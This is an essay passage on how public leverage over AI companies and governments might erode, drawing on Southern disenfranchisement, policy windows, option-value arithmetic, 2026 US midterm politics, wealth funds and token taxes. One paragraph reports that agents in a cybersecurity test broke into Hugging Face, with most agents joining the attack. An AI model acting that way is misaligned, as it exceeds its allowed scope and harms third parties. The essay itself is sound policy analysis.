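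The planters badly needed Black workers throughout, which gave them a reason to take away the workers' vote, because a state government that answered to Black voters would not have passed laws against vagrancy or against luring workers away with better pay. Black southerners had leverage because they could withhold their labor, but the planters' need for that labor also made it more profitable to stop them from withholding it.

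The system weakened when this profit fell. From the 1940s Black southerners left in large numbers, many for northern cities where they could vote. By the end of the 1950s machines picked half the cotton in the main cotton states. Sit-ins and boycotts spread from 1960. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let the federal government send officials to register voters, and required states with a record of discrimination to get federal approval for new voting rules. A federal court struck down Mississippi's poll tax the next year, and in 1967 the state elected its first Black representative since Reconstruction, Robert G. Clark Jr., according to The Marshall Project (2024).

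Black southerners regained the vote just as planters were learning to do without their labour. This counts against the view that people always lose influence when they stop being needed. Automation can remove a motive for oppressing people as well as a means of resisting. But Black southerners could also appeal to the federal government, which was more powerful than their state governments and depended on voters elsewhere. If the controllers of advanced AI had captured the national government, their opponents would have no higher government to appeal to. And a ruler who no longer wanted people's labour might still want to keep them from voting him out.

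### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have already loosened promises, though these concerned safety and corporate control, not the vote. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the pause would achieve little and might leave those rivals in front.

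That may well be correct. But rivals were also the most likely reason a pause would hurt Anthropic, so the company changed the promise in just the circumstances where it would have made a difference. It had written the policy itself and needed nobody else's permission to change it.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had formal power over the company and the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees who made the company valuable could leave, and Microsoft could hire them.

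In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company. It argued that it needed far more capital than it had once expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It withdrew that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The final arrangement, in October 2025, removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

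OpenAI loosened its original promise considerably, and the events of 2023 suggest that the right to appoint directors may give less control than it appears to. But part of the promise survived, probably because two officials outside the company could have gone to court, whereas nobody outside Anthropic had such power over its pledge.

### What makes a rule last

In the example, the elite repeals the vote when repeal costs less than it saves. A rule can therefore last because breaking it is expensive or because keeping it is cheap. If the transfer were 0.1 a year instead of 1, repeal would save only 1 in total, and the elite would keep the vote even after automation had cut the cost of repeal to 3. Advanced AI might make rules about income cheap to keep, but not rules about who is in charge.

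Repeal is less likely when several people or bodies have to agree to it. Suppose a parliament has a 20 per cent chance each year of wanting to repeal a law. If it can act alone, the law has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting twenty years. If two other bodies must agree, each with the same independent chance of wanting repeal, the law has about an 85 per cent chance. But if one party controls all three bodies, the chance falls back to about 1 per cent. In 1936 a Mississippi sharecropper told a federal official that the politician, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords. Their offices could formally check one another, but the people who held them had the same interests. A rule on AI would be safer if those who could veto its repeal had different sources of income and did not all rely on the same company's systems.

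The people who benefit from a rule also have to be able to defend it. British pensioners got most of their winter payments back because they could vote, and freed people in the American South lost the vote partly because their employers owned the land they lived on. This condition is the hardest to meet after advanced AI, because strikes would have lost much of their force. A public body with its own income and lawyers could defend the rule even if the people who benefit from it had nothing to withhold. But the government could try to take over that body, as planters won over the Freedmen's Bureau.

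Handing over assets at the start avoids some of this, because the elite then has to take them back rather than simply stop paying. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland around 1950, when its government feared a communist revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson count the country among those that stayed fairly equal and did not become democratic until much later. The farmers kept their land through decades of dictatorship, without a vote that could have protected it. The freed people who settled on the coast also had land, but without secure titles, and they lost it within a year or so. Shares in AI companies would be no safer if a board could issue enough new ones to make them worthless. The funds that share out oil money in Alaska and Norway are a milder form of handing over assets, since the state still holds them.

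A rule needs an enforcer that the people it binds do not control. Federal troops enforced the Fifteenth Amendment in the South until 1877, and federal officials did so again after 1965. In between, the federal government had the means to enforce it but not enough reason to. An outside enforcer therefore also needs an interest in upholding the rule. Northern politicians had one by the 1960s, because many Black voters now lived in their states. For AI, the enforcer could be a foreign government with its own AI systems, a court that controls access to data centres, or AI trained to follow the law, but any of these might be bought, captured or altered.

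Every one of these protections also makes a bad rule harder to correct. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let federal officials supervise elections in the South. Southern senators filibustered it until it failed, and for decades afterwards they used the same Senate rules to block civil rights laws. From 1890 onwards, a veto that could have protected Black voters in 1877 protected the people who had disenfranchised them. A society that makes its first rules for AI very hard to repeal could likewise be stuck with a mistake.

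## When policy can be changed, and the choice between acting early and waiting

A society that waits until it understands AI better can avoid some mistakes in its rules. But if the public is losing leverage, it may have less power to get good rules passed by then. Even a public with plenty of leverage cannot get a major law whenever it wants one, because legislators have to notice a problem, have a proposal in front of them and want to pass it.

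### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied how the United States government made health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described policy windows, limited periods in which a change is politically possible. A window opens when policymakers recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready, and political conditions give policymakers a motive and an opportunity to adopt it.

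Suppose a car injures a child outside a school. If parents have already designed a crossing and found the money for it, the council may approve it within weeks. If the design starts only after the accident and takes a year, the councillors may be busy with a flood by the time it is ready. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that attention shifts quickly between problems, while a proposal may need years of revision before experts think it workable and politicians think it affordable. Many opportunities for change arise, but most pass before anyone can use them, so people who want a change often prepare it first and wait for a problem that it could solve.

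Public support alone does not keep a policy window open. After a mass shooting in the United States, support for stricter gun laws can rise by up to 20 per cent, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. More than 90 per cent of Americans supported universal background checks, and Congress still did not require them. A window can also close because the problem seems to have gone away, a key person leaves, or supporters of change cannot agree on one proposal, according to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library.

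Kingdon's framework is better at explaining old laws than at predicting new ones, since anyone can say after a law has passed that a policy window must have been open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report the complaint in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that researchers use the framework's vocabulary without sharing definitions.

### Collingridge's dilemma

It is especially hard to have a good proposal ready in time when a technology is new. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

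A city in 1910 could have kept cars out of its centre fairly easily, but few people knew what cars would do to it. By 1960, when many families had bought houses they could reach only by car, keeping cars out was harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to groups like these families, which form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

The second half of the dilemma could be worse for AI than it was for cars. Drivers and car makers made it hard to restrict cars, but they did not take away other people's ability to demand restrictions. If advanced AI reduced the public's leverage, late attempts to control it might fail even if nearly everybody supported them.

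Controls imposed late sometimes work. Companies had sold CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for about half a century before governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. The manufacturers could sell substitutes, and they did not control the governments.

People are also rarely completely ignorant about a new technology early on. Genus and Stirling point out that they can avoid big mistakes by using what they know about similar decisions. For example, people know a good deal about police forces that answer to one person, even though nobody knows what police software will be able to do in 2035. Collingridge also recommended keeping several options available, making decisions easy to correct, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A government that followed this advice might buy its tax and police software from different suppliers and keep enough trained staff to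 switch either system off.

### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a value on keeping options open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a society should develop wild land if it cannot undo the development and may later learn more about what the land is worth.

Suppose a dam would gain a country 10, or lose it 8 if the valley to be flooded contains a valuable plant. The chances are even, so building now gains 1 on average. If a survey next year would settle the question, the country could wait and build only if the survey found no plant. Waiting gains 5 on average, ignoring a year's lost electricity. The extra 4 is the option value of waiting.

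Option value, the benefit of keeping future choices open, can be a reason either to act early on AI or to wait. A society should act early to prevent a shift of power that nobody could undo, but it should wait until it knows more before passing a policy that nobody could undo.

Which consideration wins depends on how well late action would work. Suppose that acting now costs 2 and always works. If nobody acts, there is a 30 per cent chance of a loss of 10, which is 3 on average, so acting now is better than never acting. A government could also wait until it knew whether the loss was coming. Acting then would still cost 2, but it would work only with probability w. The average cost of waiting is

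0.3 × [2 + 10 × (1 − w)] = 3.6 − 3w

This is less than 2 when w is more than about 53 per cent.

| Chance that late action works (w) | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | Wait |
| 80% | 1.2 | Wait |
| 53% | 2.0 | No difference |
| 40% | 2.4 | Act now |
| 20% | 3.0 | Act now |

In ordinary politics, w is often high. A council that waits to see whether a junction is dangerous can still build a roundabout later. Those who want to settle AI policy early are in effect claiming that w will fall, because the people who would have to accept a late rule will need the public less.

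The comparison changes if the early policy might be a mistake. Suppose the policy cannot be repealed and has a one in five chance of doing additional damage of 5. The expected damage from acting now is then 3, and waiting is better whenever w is above 20 per cent. If parliament could repeal the policy after additional damage of only 0.5, the expected damage from acting now would be 2.1, and waiting would be better only when w was above 50 per cent. Both comparisons assume that a late policy would avoid the mistake. Strong protections against repeal therefore suit rules that legislators are fairly sure about, such as a ban on anyone secretly controlling a government's AI systems. They are much less suitable for technical limits, which may be out of date in a year.

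The example also assumes that a government which waits will find out in time. If it spotted only seven in ten of the coming losses, w would have to be above 68 per cent to justify waiting. People planning to seize power would try to hide their plans, so this correction may matter more for power grabs than for unemployment.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to settle who would control nuclear weapons while it was the only country that had them. The public already knew about Hiroshima. By March a committee of American officials and scientists had drafted a detailed proposal, and in June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations.

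He offered to put all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, under an international authority with its own inspectors. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, get rid of those it had and share what it knew. The authority would punish violators, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto and distrusted an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. Baruch's plan would let the Americans keep their bombs while inspectors toured Soviet factories, while the Soviet plan would make the Americans disarm before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Each government was asking the other to trust a promise about what it would do later. In December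 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The United States could no longer offer to give up a monopoly, and both countries now had weapons programmes to protect. The American stockpile had grown from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 170. In January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

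A better offer in 1946 probably would not have succeeded, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. In Kingdon's terms, the world had a problem and a proposal, but the politics may never have been favorable. Late action still achieved something. Governments agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 and signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and most countries have never built any. But these agreements left the bombs with the governments that already had them, which Baruch's plan was meant to prevent.

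### The window in the United States in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. By September, American lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) warned that regulation might take a while. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the most Congress could plausibly do before the midterm elections was pass a fairly weak measure on electricity costs.

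Democrats then took control of Congress from the Republicans in the elections on 3 November, winning at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a major factor. Voters still ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy higher (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found much the same.

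How much Americans seem to care about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a Free Systems essay from May, the political scientist Andrew Hall cited a Fox News poll that let people name the most important issue in their own words, and at most 1 per cent named AI. Opinion may have shifted by November, but some voters probably think about AI mainly when a pollster brings it up. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, also from May, reports that a majority seemed optimistic about AI's overall impact. But in the exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

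Most opposition to data centres also has little to do with who controls AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cites an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent of respondents and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry.

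Whatever their reasons, these voters have leverage that does not depend on their jobs. AI companies need land, water, electricity and permits, and voters chose to restrict data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. A company refused by one town can build elsewhere, but Texas would be harder to replace. It accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026), and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium. This leverage will shrink once companies have built the data centres they need, unless states can also restrict those already running.

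### Money, and the fight over state laws

Two groups with money from the AI industry spent heavily on the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter oversight. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and others |
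| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost. The overall election records are weaker evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Florida's governor-elect Byron Donalds, whom it backed, later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

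The industry's critics also had some effect on its spending. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. According to an analysis by The Intercept, cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stayed out of contested general-election races when they saw how voters felt. But supporters of regulation depend on industry money too. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). A company that funds a campaign for regulation may get more say over the rules than the voters who want them.

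Opponents of regulation only need to block a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would have to win over at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Congress has been unable to act, but states have passed AI laws, which the White House and the technology industry have tried to override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and in March 2026 the White House called for a single national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of these efforts has produced a federal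 law. They may still have had an effect, since Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

After the election Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the leading House bill, proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. Industry representatives reply that different rules in different states are hardest on small companies, which would be a drawback for anyone worried about concentrated power. But even a temporary ban on state rules could last a long time by the standards of AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia on a proposal to override state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If the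 length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in that time.

### Has the backlash started?

Hall argued in May that Americans were anxious about AI but that a real backlash, with demands for punitive policies, had not begun. He expects one if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. He admits that the number is arbitrary, but he chose it because the president's party has recently lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. Losing two points of the vote would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024.

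Other people think the pressure has already arrived. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called the midterms an early tremor of a bigger earthquake, and that Bores described alliances with the worst parts of the AI industry as "kryptonite for a campaign". Both men are campaigners with an interest in saying so. Ramamurti is more cautious. He considers AI a lower-tier concern, but one that is rising faster than any other, and expects it to be a leading economic issue by the 2028 presidential primaries.

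Events since May count partly against Hall. He wrote that no politician was pushing a radical agenda, but in September Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI, and in November voters banned or restricted data centres in dozens of places. His prediction about unemployment is untested and may stay that way. In a survey he cites, economists forecast unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. They expected more people to leave the labour force, and the unemployment rate does not count people who have stopped looking for work.

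Relying on job losses to make policy change possible would also be risky, because by then many of the people affected could no longer strike for a say in who controls the companies.

Hall's advice is sound even if his forecast is wrong. He thinks governments in a crisis adopt whatever proposals are already available, so researchers should spend the years beforehand drafting and testing better ones. In the earlier example, suppose preparation costs 0.3 and raises w from 40 to 80 per cent. Preparing and then waiting costs 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for acting now and 2.4 for waiting unprepared.

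He also proposes rules that take effect automatically. A legislature could pass a law now requiring AI companies to share their profits with displaced workers if unemployment rose above a certain level. The companies would pay nothing if the job losses never came, so they might resist less. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment is high enough. For AI, legislators would need a better trigger than the unemployment rate alone, perhaps one that also counted people who had left the labour force. Someone independent of the government would have to measure it.

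So far, few of the proposals ready for the new Congress would do much to protect public leverage. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists bills on data centres' energy use, AI incident reporting, emergency shutdowns and worker retraining. Ramamurti is surprised by how few ideas American policymakers have for giving workers a say in how employers use AI. If the new Congress does pass a major AI law, it may well address electricity costs and rogue agents but postpone the question of who controls the technology.

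### Slowing development to gain time

If w falls as AI improves, slower improvement would give the public more time to act. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and working towards international cooperation. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Evaluators could check whether companies were keeping an agreement to slow down, though their presence alone wouldn't slow development. The bill from Sanders and Casar would go further and stop advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect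 the public.

Many people object that a country that slows AI development alone may hand the lead to a rival. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Supporters of a slowdown need an agreement that China would accept and that both countries could verify. The Baruch Plan failed over much the same problem, although rivals can agree more easily when neither has a monopoly to give up.

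A slowdown also has drawbacks at home. If AI would have led to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, a year's delay would mean about that many more deaths. Chip makers would presumably keep improving their chips during a pause, so AI progress could be unusually fast once the pause ended.

A slowdown could itself concentrate power, which is the most important objection to it for public leverage. If the leading companies agreed how fast to advance, they would also be agreeing not to compete, and they might get the government to hold back newcomers. A president who wanted to control advanced models would have a strong reason to take over an agency that decided who could train them. If the rules limited only what companies released, their staff could keep using better systems than anyone else had. A slowdown would therefore have to cover models that companies use internally, and courts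 and legislators would need to be able to check the agency.

Even a well-designed slowdown helps only if people use the time. In the example, if w rose from 40 to 70 per cent, waiting would lead to an average loss of 1.5 instead of 2.4. Slowing down and waiting would then be better than acting now only if the slowdown itself caused a loss of less than 0.5. If legislators spent the extra year arguing about something else, w might not rise at all.

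### Why nobody can date the closing

The evidence does not support a precise date after which it will be too late to act. Experts' dates for AGI are decades apart, and even short-term trends give widely different forecasts. An AI system that can complete 16-hour tasks needs about seven more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. That would take about 20 months at the pace METR measured from 2024, or nearly four years at the average pace since 2019. Neither estimate covers when companies and governments would trust such a system enough to replace their staff with it, or how long voters could still influence them afterwards.

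There is also more than one opportunity to change policy. A state can set conditions on a data centre most easily before it approves construction. Political opportunities can return, and the 2028 presidential election could remove the threat of a veto. But a new Congress cannot bring back police officers who retired after software replaced them.

People who announce deadlines have often been wrong. Hall recalls that in the 1960s many educated people were certain that a "population bomb" would become the defining problem of their time. Officials have also believed they had more time than they did. In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by the middle of 1953, about five years away, but the Soviets tested one less than fourteen months later.

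## Policies that spread ownership, income and bargaining power

Nobody knows how long the public's leverage will last, so people should prefer early policies that would still work once it is gone. Most current proposals would give the public money from AI, but only a few would give the public any control over the companies that earn it.

A government that paid everyone an income out of taxes on AI could threaten to stop the payments, so the income would provide welfare without giving people leverage. Money strengthens people's bargaining position while they are still needed. A nurse with a year's savings can stay on strike longer than a nurse with none, but those savings would help her bargain very little once the hospital could run without her.

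### Oil funds in Norway and Alaska

A public wealth fund invests money on behalf of a whole population. Norway's parliament created one in 1990. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into the fund, which invests only abroad and owns at most 10 per cent of any listed company. A 2001 guideline says governments should spend no more than the fund's expected return over time. They first estimated that return at 4 per cent a year, and have used 3 per cent since 2017. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, values the fund at more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. A 3 per cent return would be about $11,700 per citizen each year, but the money goes into the government's budget rather than directly to people.

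Parliament could drop the guideline by a simple majority, so the fund protects Norwegians only while parliament answers to them. Because the fund's investments are abroad, its income wouldn't fall even if every Norwegian went on strike. That would help a good government through a recession, but also a bad one through a general strike. Income of this kind could make rulers less dependent on their people, a concern familiar from the debate about rentier states.

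In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Legislators cannot spend the principal unless voters approve another amendment. Since 1982 the fund's earnings have paid for a yearly cash dividend to nearly every resident, but only an ordinary law protects the dividend.

Alaskans defended the dividend from their state's oil fund well at first. In an advisory vote in 1999, about 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The next year the state's supreme court ruled that, as with most other spending, the legislature must approve the dividend annually and the governor can veto it. Mike Dunleavy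 won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators mostly refused to pay them. In 2025 each resident got $1,000, compared with more than $3,000 under the old formula.

Alaskans lost much of their dividend money to cuts, even though they had the vote, a popular cause and a formula written into law. People with no other leverage would presumably find a dividend even harder to defend. The fund's principal, which the constitution protects, is intact. The cuts may have been sensible, because Alaska has no state income tax and full dividends would have left less for schools.

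### Public stakes in AI companies

Norway and Alaska had a strong claim to their oil money because the state already owned the oil. AI companies belong to private investors, so a government would have to buy shares, take them or accept them as a gift. The blogger Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the comparison to work.

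A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Congress would draw up a list of candidates, the president would nominate members from it, and the Senate would confirm them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Before he introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each company's board.

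Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. However, TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in June. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its shares every year to raise the cash. After ten years the public's stake would have fallen from 50 to about 30 per cent, so the public would have given up some control of the companies in exchange for income.

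Once the companies made large profits, the fund could pay people without selling anything. The table shows what each American would get if the companies paid out all their profits and the government divided its share equally. The calculation assumes that American output is now $32 trillion and leaves out any fall in other taxes.

| Yearly profits of American AI companies | Public owns 5% | Public owns 50% |
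|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $74 | $740 |
| $3.2 trillion (10% of present output) | $470 | $4,700 |
| $25.6 trillion (40% of an economy twice as large) | $3,800 | $38,000 |

Industry figures have discussed public stakes of only 1 to 5 per cent, according to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*, and a stake of 5 per cent would not replace anyone's wages, even in the last row. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and President Trump said he was considering ways to make the public a partner in AI companies, which he expected would make people like AI more. Sanders told the Associated Press, in a story Newsday carried, that people like Trump and Sam Altman might hope to "buy off the public" with 5 per cent of profits. Whatever their motives, a public that accepted a small payment instead of control would make the same mistake as the workers who settle for yearly payments just before they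 lose the power to threaten a revolt.

Sanders's plan would give a few people a great deal of power. This is the main concern in the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*, and it is reasonable. Four commissioners could block any shareholder decision at every large AI company in the country, and with a few allied investors they could make such decisions themselves. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it could fill those four seats with loyalists. The plan would shift control from a few executives to a few appointees, who would answer to voters only as long as elections worked.

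A government that owns shares in AI companies also loses money when it restrains them. If a safety rule cut the value of the $7 trillion fund by 10 per cent, the loss would equal two years of payments to the public. Zuckerman suspects AI companies are interested in public ownership partly as insurance against regulation.

Shares in people's own names might be harder to take away. The Trump Accounts give $1,000 to each American citizen born between 2025 and 2028. TAG24 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would like to put AI shares into these accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund. According to Financial Express' *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance* (2026), Elon Musk would instead have the Treasury send people money directly, which would leave them with no property to defend.

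People who own shares in a company may still have no control over it. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids*. Its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes however small their economic stake becomes, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Other shareholders therefore could not outvote the founders, even if every child in America owned shares.

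People can also sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many badly needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and much of Russian industry soon belonged to a few rich men. A government could forbid people to sell AI shares, but it would have to keep enforcing the ban.

An ownership scheme would therefore be most likely to outlast the public's other leverage if the shares carried votes, nobody could dilute or sell them, and the people casting the votes did not all depend on the same politicians. No scheme under serious discussion meets all of these conditions. In June, TAG24 gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. The Democrats' victory in November helps it only a little, because they will still lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need.

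Politicians in other countries have taken up the idea. In August, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*, though the government has not decided how to pay for it. Malaysia cannot tax the stock of American companies the way Sanders proposes, so it would need another way to get a share of their profits.

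### A tax on tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax AI where people use it. AI companies charge customers by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. Under a 10 per cent token tax, a company that sold $1 of tokens to someone in Malaysia would owe the Malaysian government 10 cents, even if the model ran in Texas. The company could not avoid the tax by moving its headquarters to a country with lower rates.

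An AI company taxed on the tokens it sells could lie about how many it had sold. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that the cloud company running the model keep its own count and report the tax due. If nobody could verify the count from outside the model, the government would charge a standard amount based on the average use of that kind of model, an idea they take from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors could examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that only this last method would work today. Companies would resist it because it could expose their trade secrets. A company that ran an open model on its own computers would also have no cloud provider to report its tax.

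A token tax would replace some of the revenue that governments lose when wages fall. Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass it early, because a state that no longer depends on its workers would have little reason to tax AI companies for their benefit. But a state that relied on token taxes would also depend less on its workers, so the tax could itself help weaken the state's reason to act for their benefit.

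One advantage of the tax over oil revenue is that it would give a government some reason to keep its people prosperous. Irwin and colleagues would charge it only on final use, so it would raise money only while people could afford AI services. This reason would hold only if people earned their money from sources other than the state. If they lived on state payments, the government would get back only $10 of every $100 it paid them, so it would save money by stopping the payments.

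Taxing only final use also means a bank could buy AI to replace its call centre and apparently pay no tax on the purchase. This avoids discouraging investment, but machines keep much of their tax advantage over workers, which Irwin and colleagues say such taxes should remove.

Economists will worry that the tax would reduce output. Suppose an AI translation costs $10 to provide and is worth $10.50 to a customer. A 10 per cent tax raises the price to $11, so she doesn't buy it. She loses 50 cents of benefit and the government collects nothing. Irwin and colleagues reply that the tax could exempt small companies and start only when AI profits became very large. They also want economists to model how much of the tax companies would pass on to customers. Congress might meet less resistance if it passed the law now but had it take effect later, an approach similar to Andrew Hall's proposal for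 rules with automatic triggers.

At first the token tax would raise little. If Americans spent $200 billion a year on taxable tokens, a 10 per cent tax would bring in at most $20 billion, less than half a per cent of federal revenue. Irwin and colleagues prefer it to a tax on computing operations because doubling a model's efficiency would halve the tax on operations, while the model's tokens would still replace the same amount of work. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so if greater efficiency halved the price of tokens, it would halve the tax too, unless people bought more.

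Small countries would also have to deal with the United States, which threatened several European governments with tariffs over their taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy rules. In late 2026 the token tax was still a research proposal. Senator Elizabeth Warren has separately called for a levy on AI companies to support displaced workers, according to TAG24.

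### Promises to share a windfall

Companies could also commit to sharing extreme profits before anyone knows who will make them. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a company sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of its profits once they exceed a certain fraction of world output. Signing early should be cheap, because no company can count on ever earning that much.

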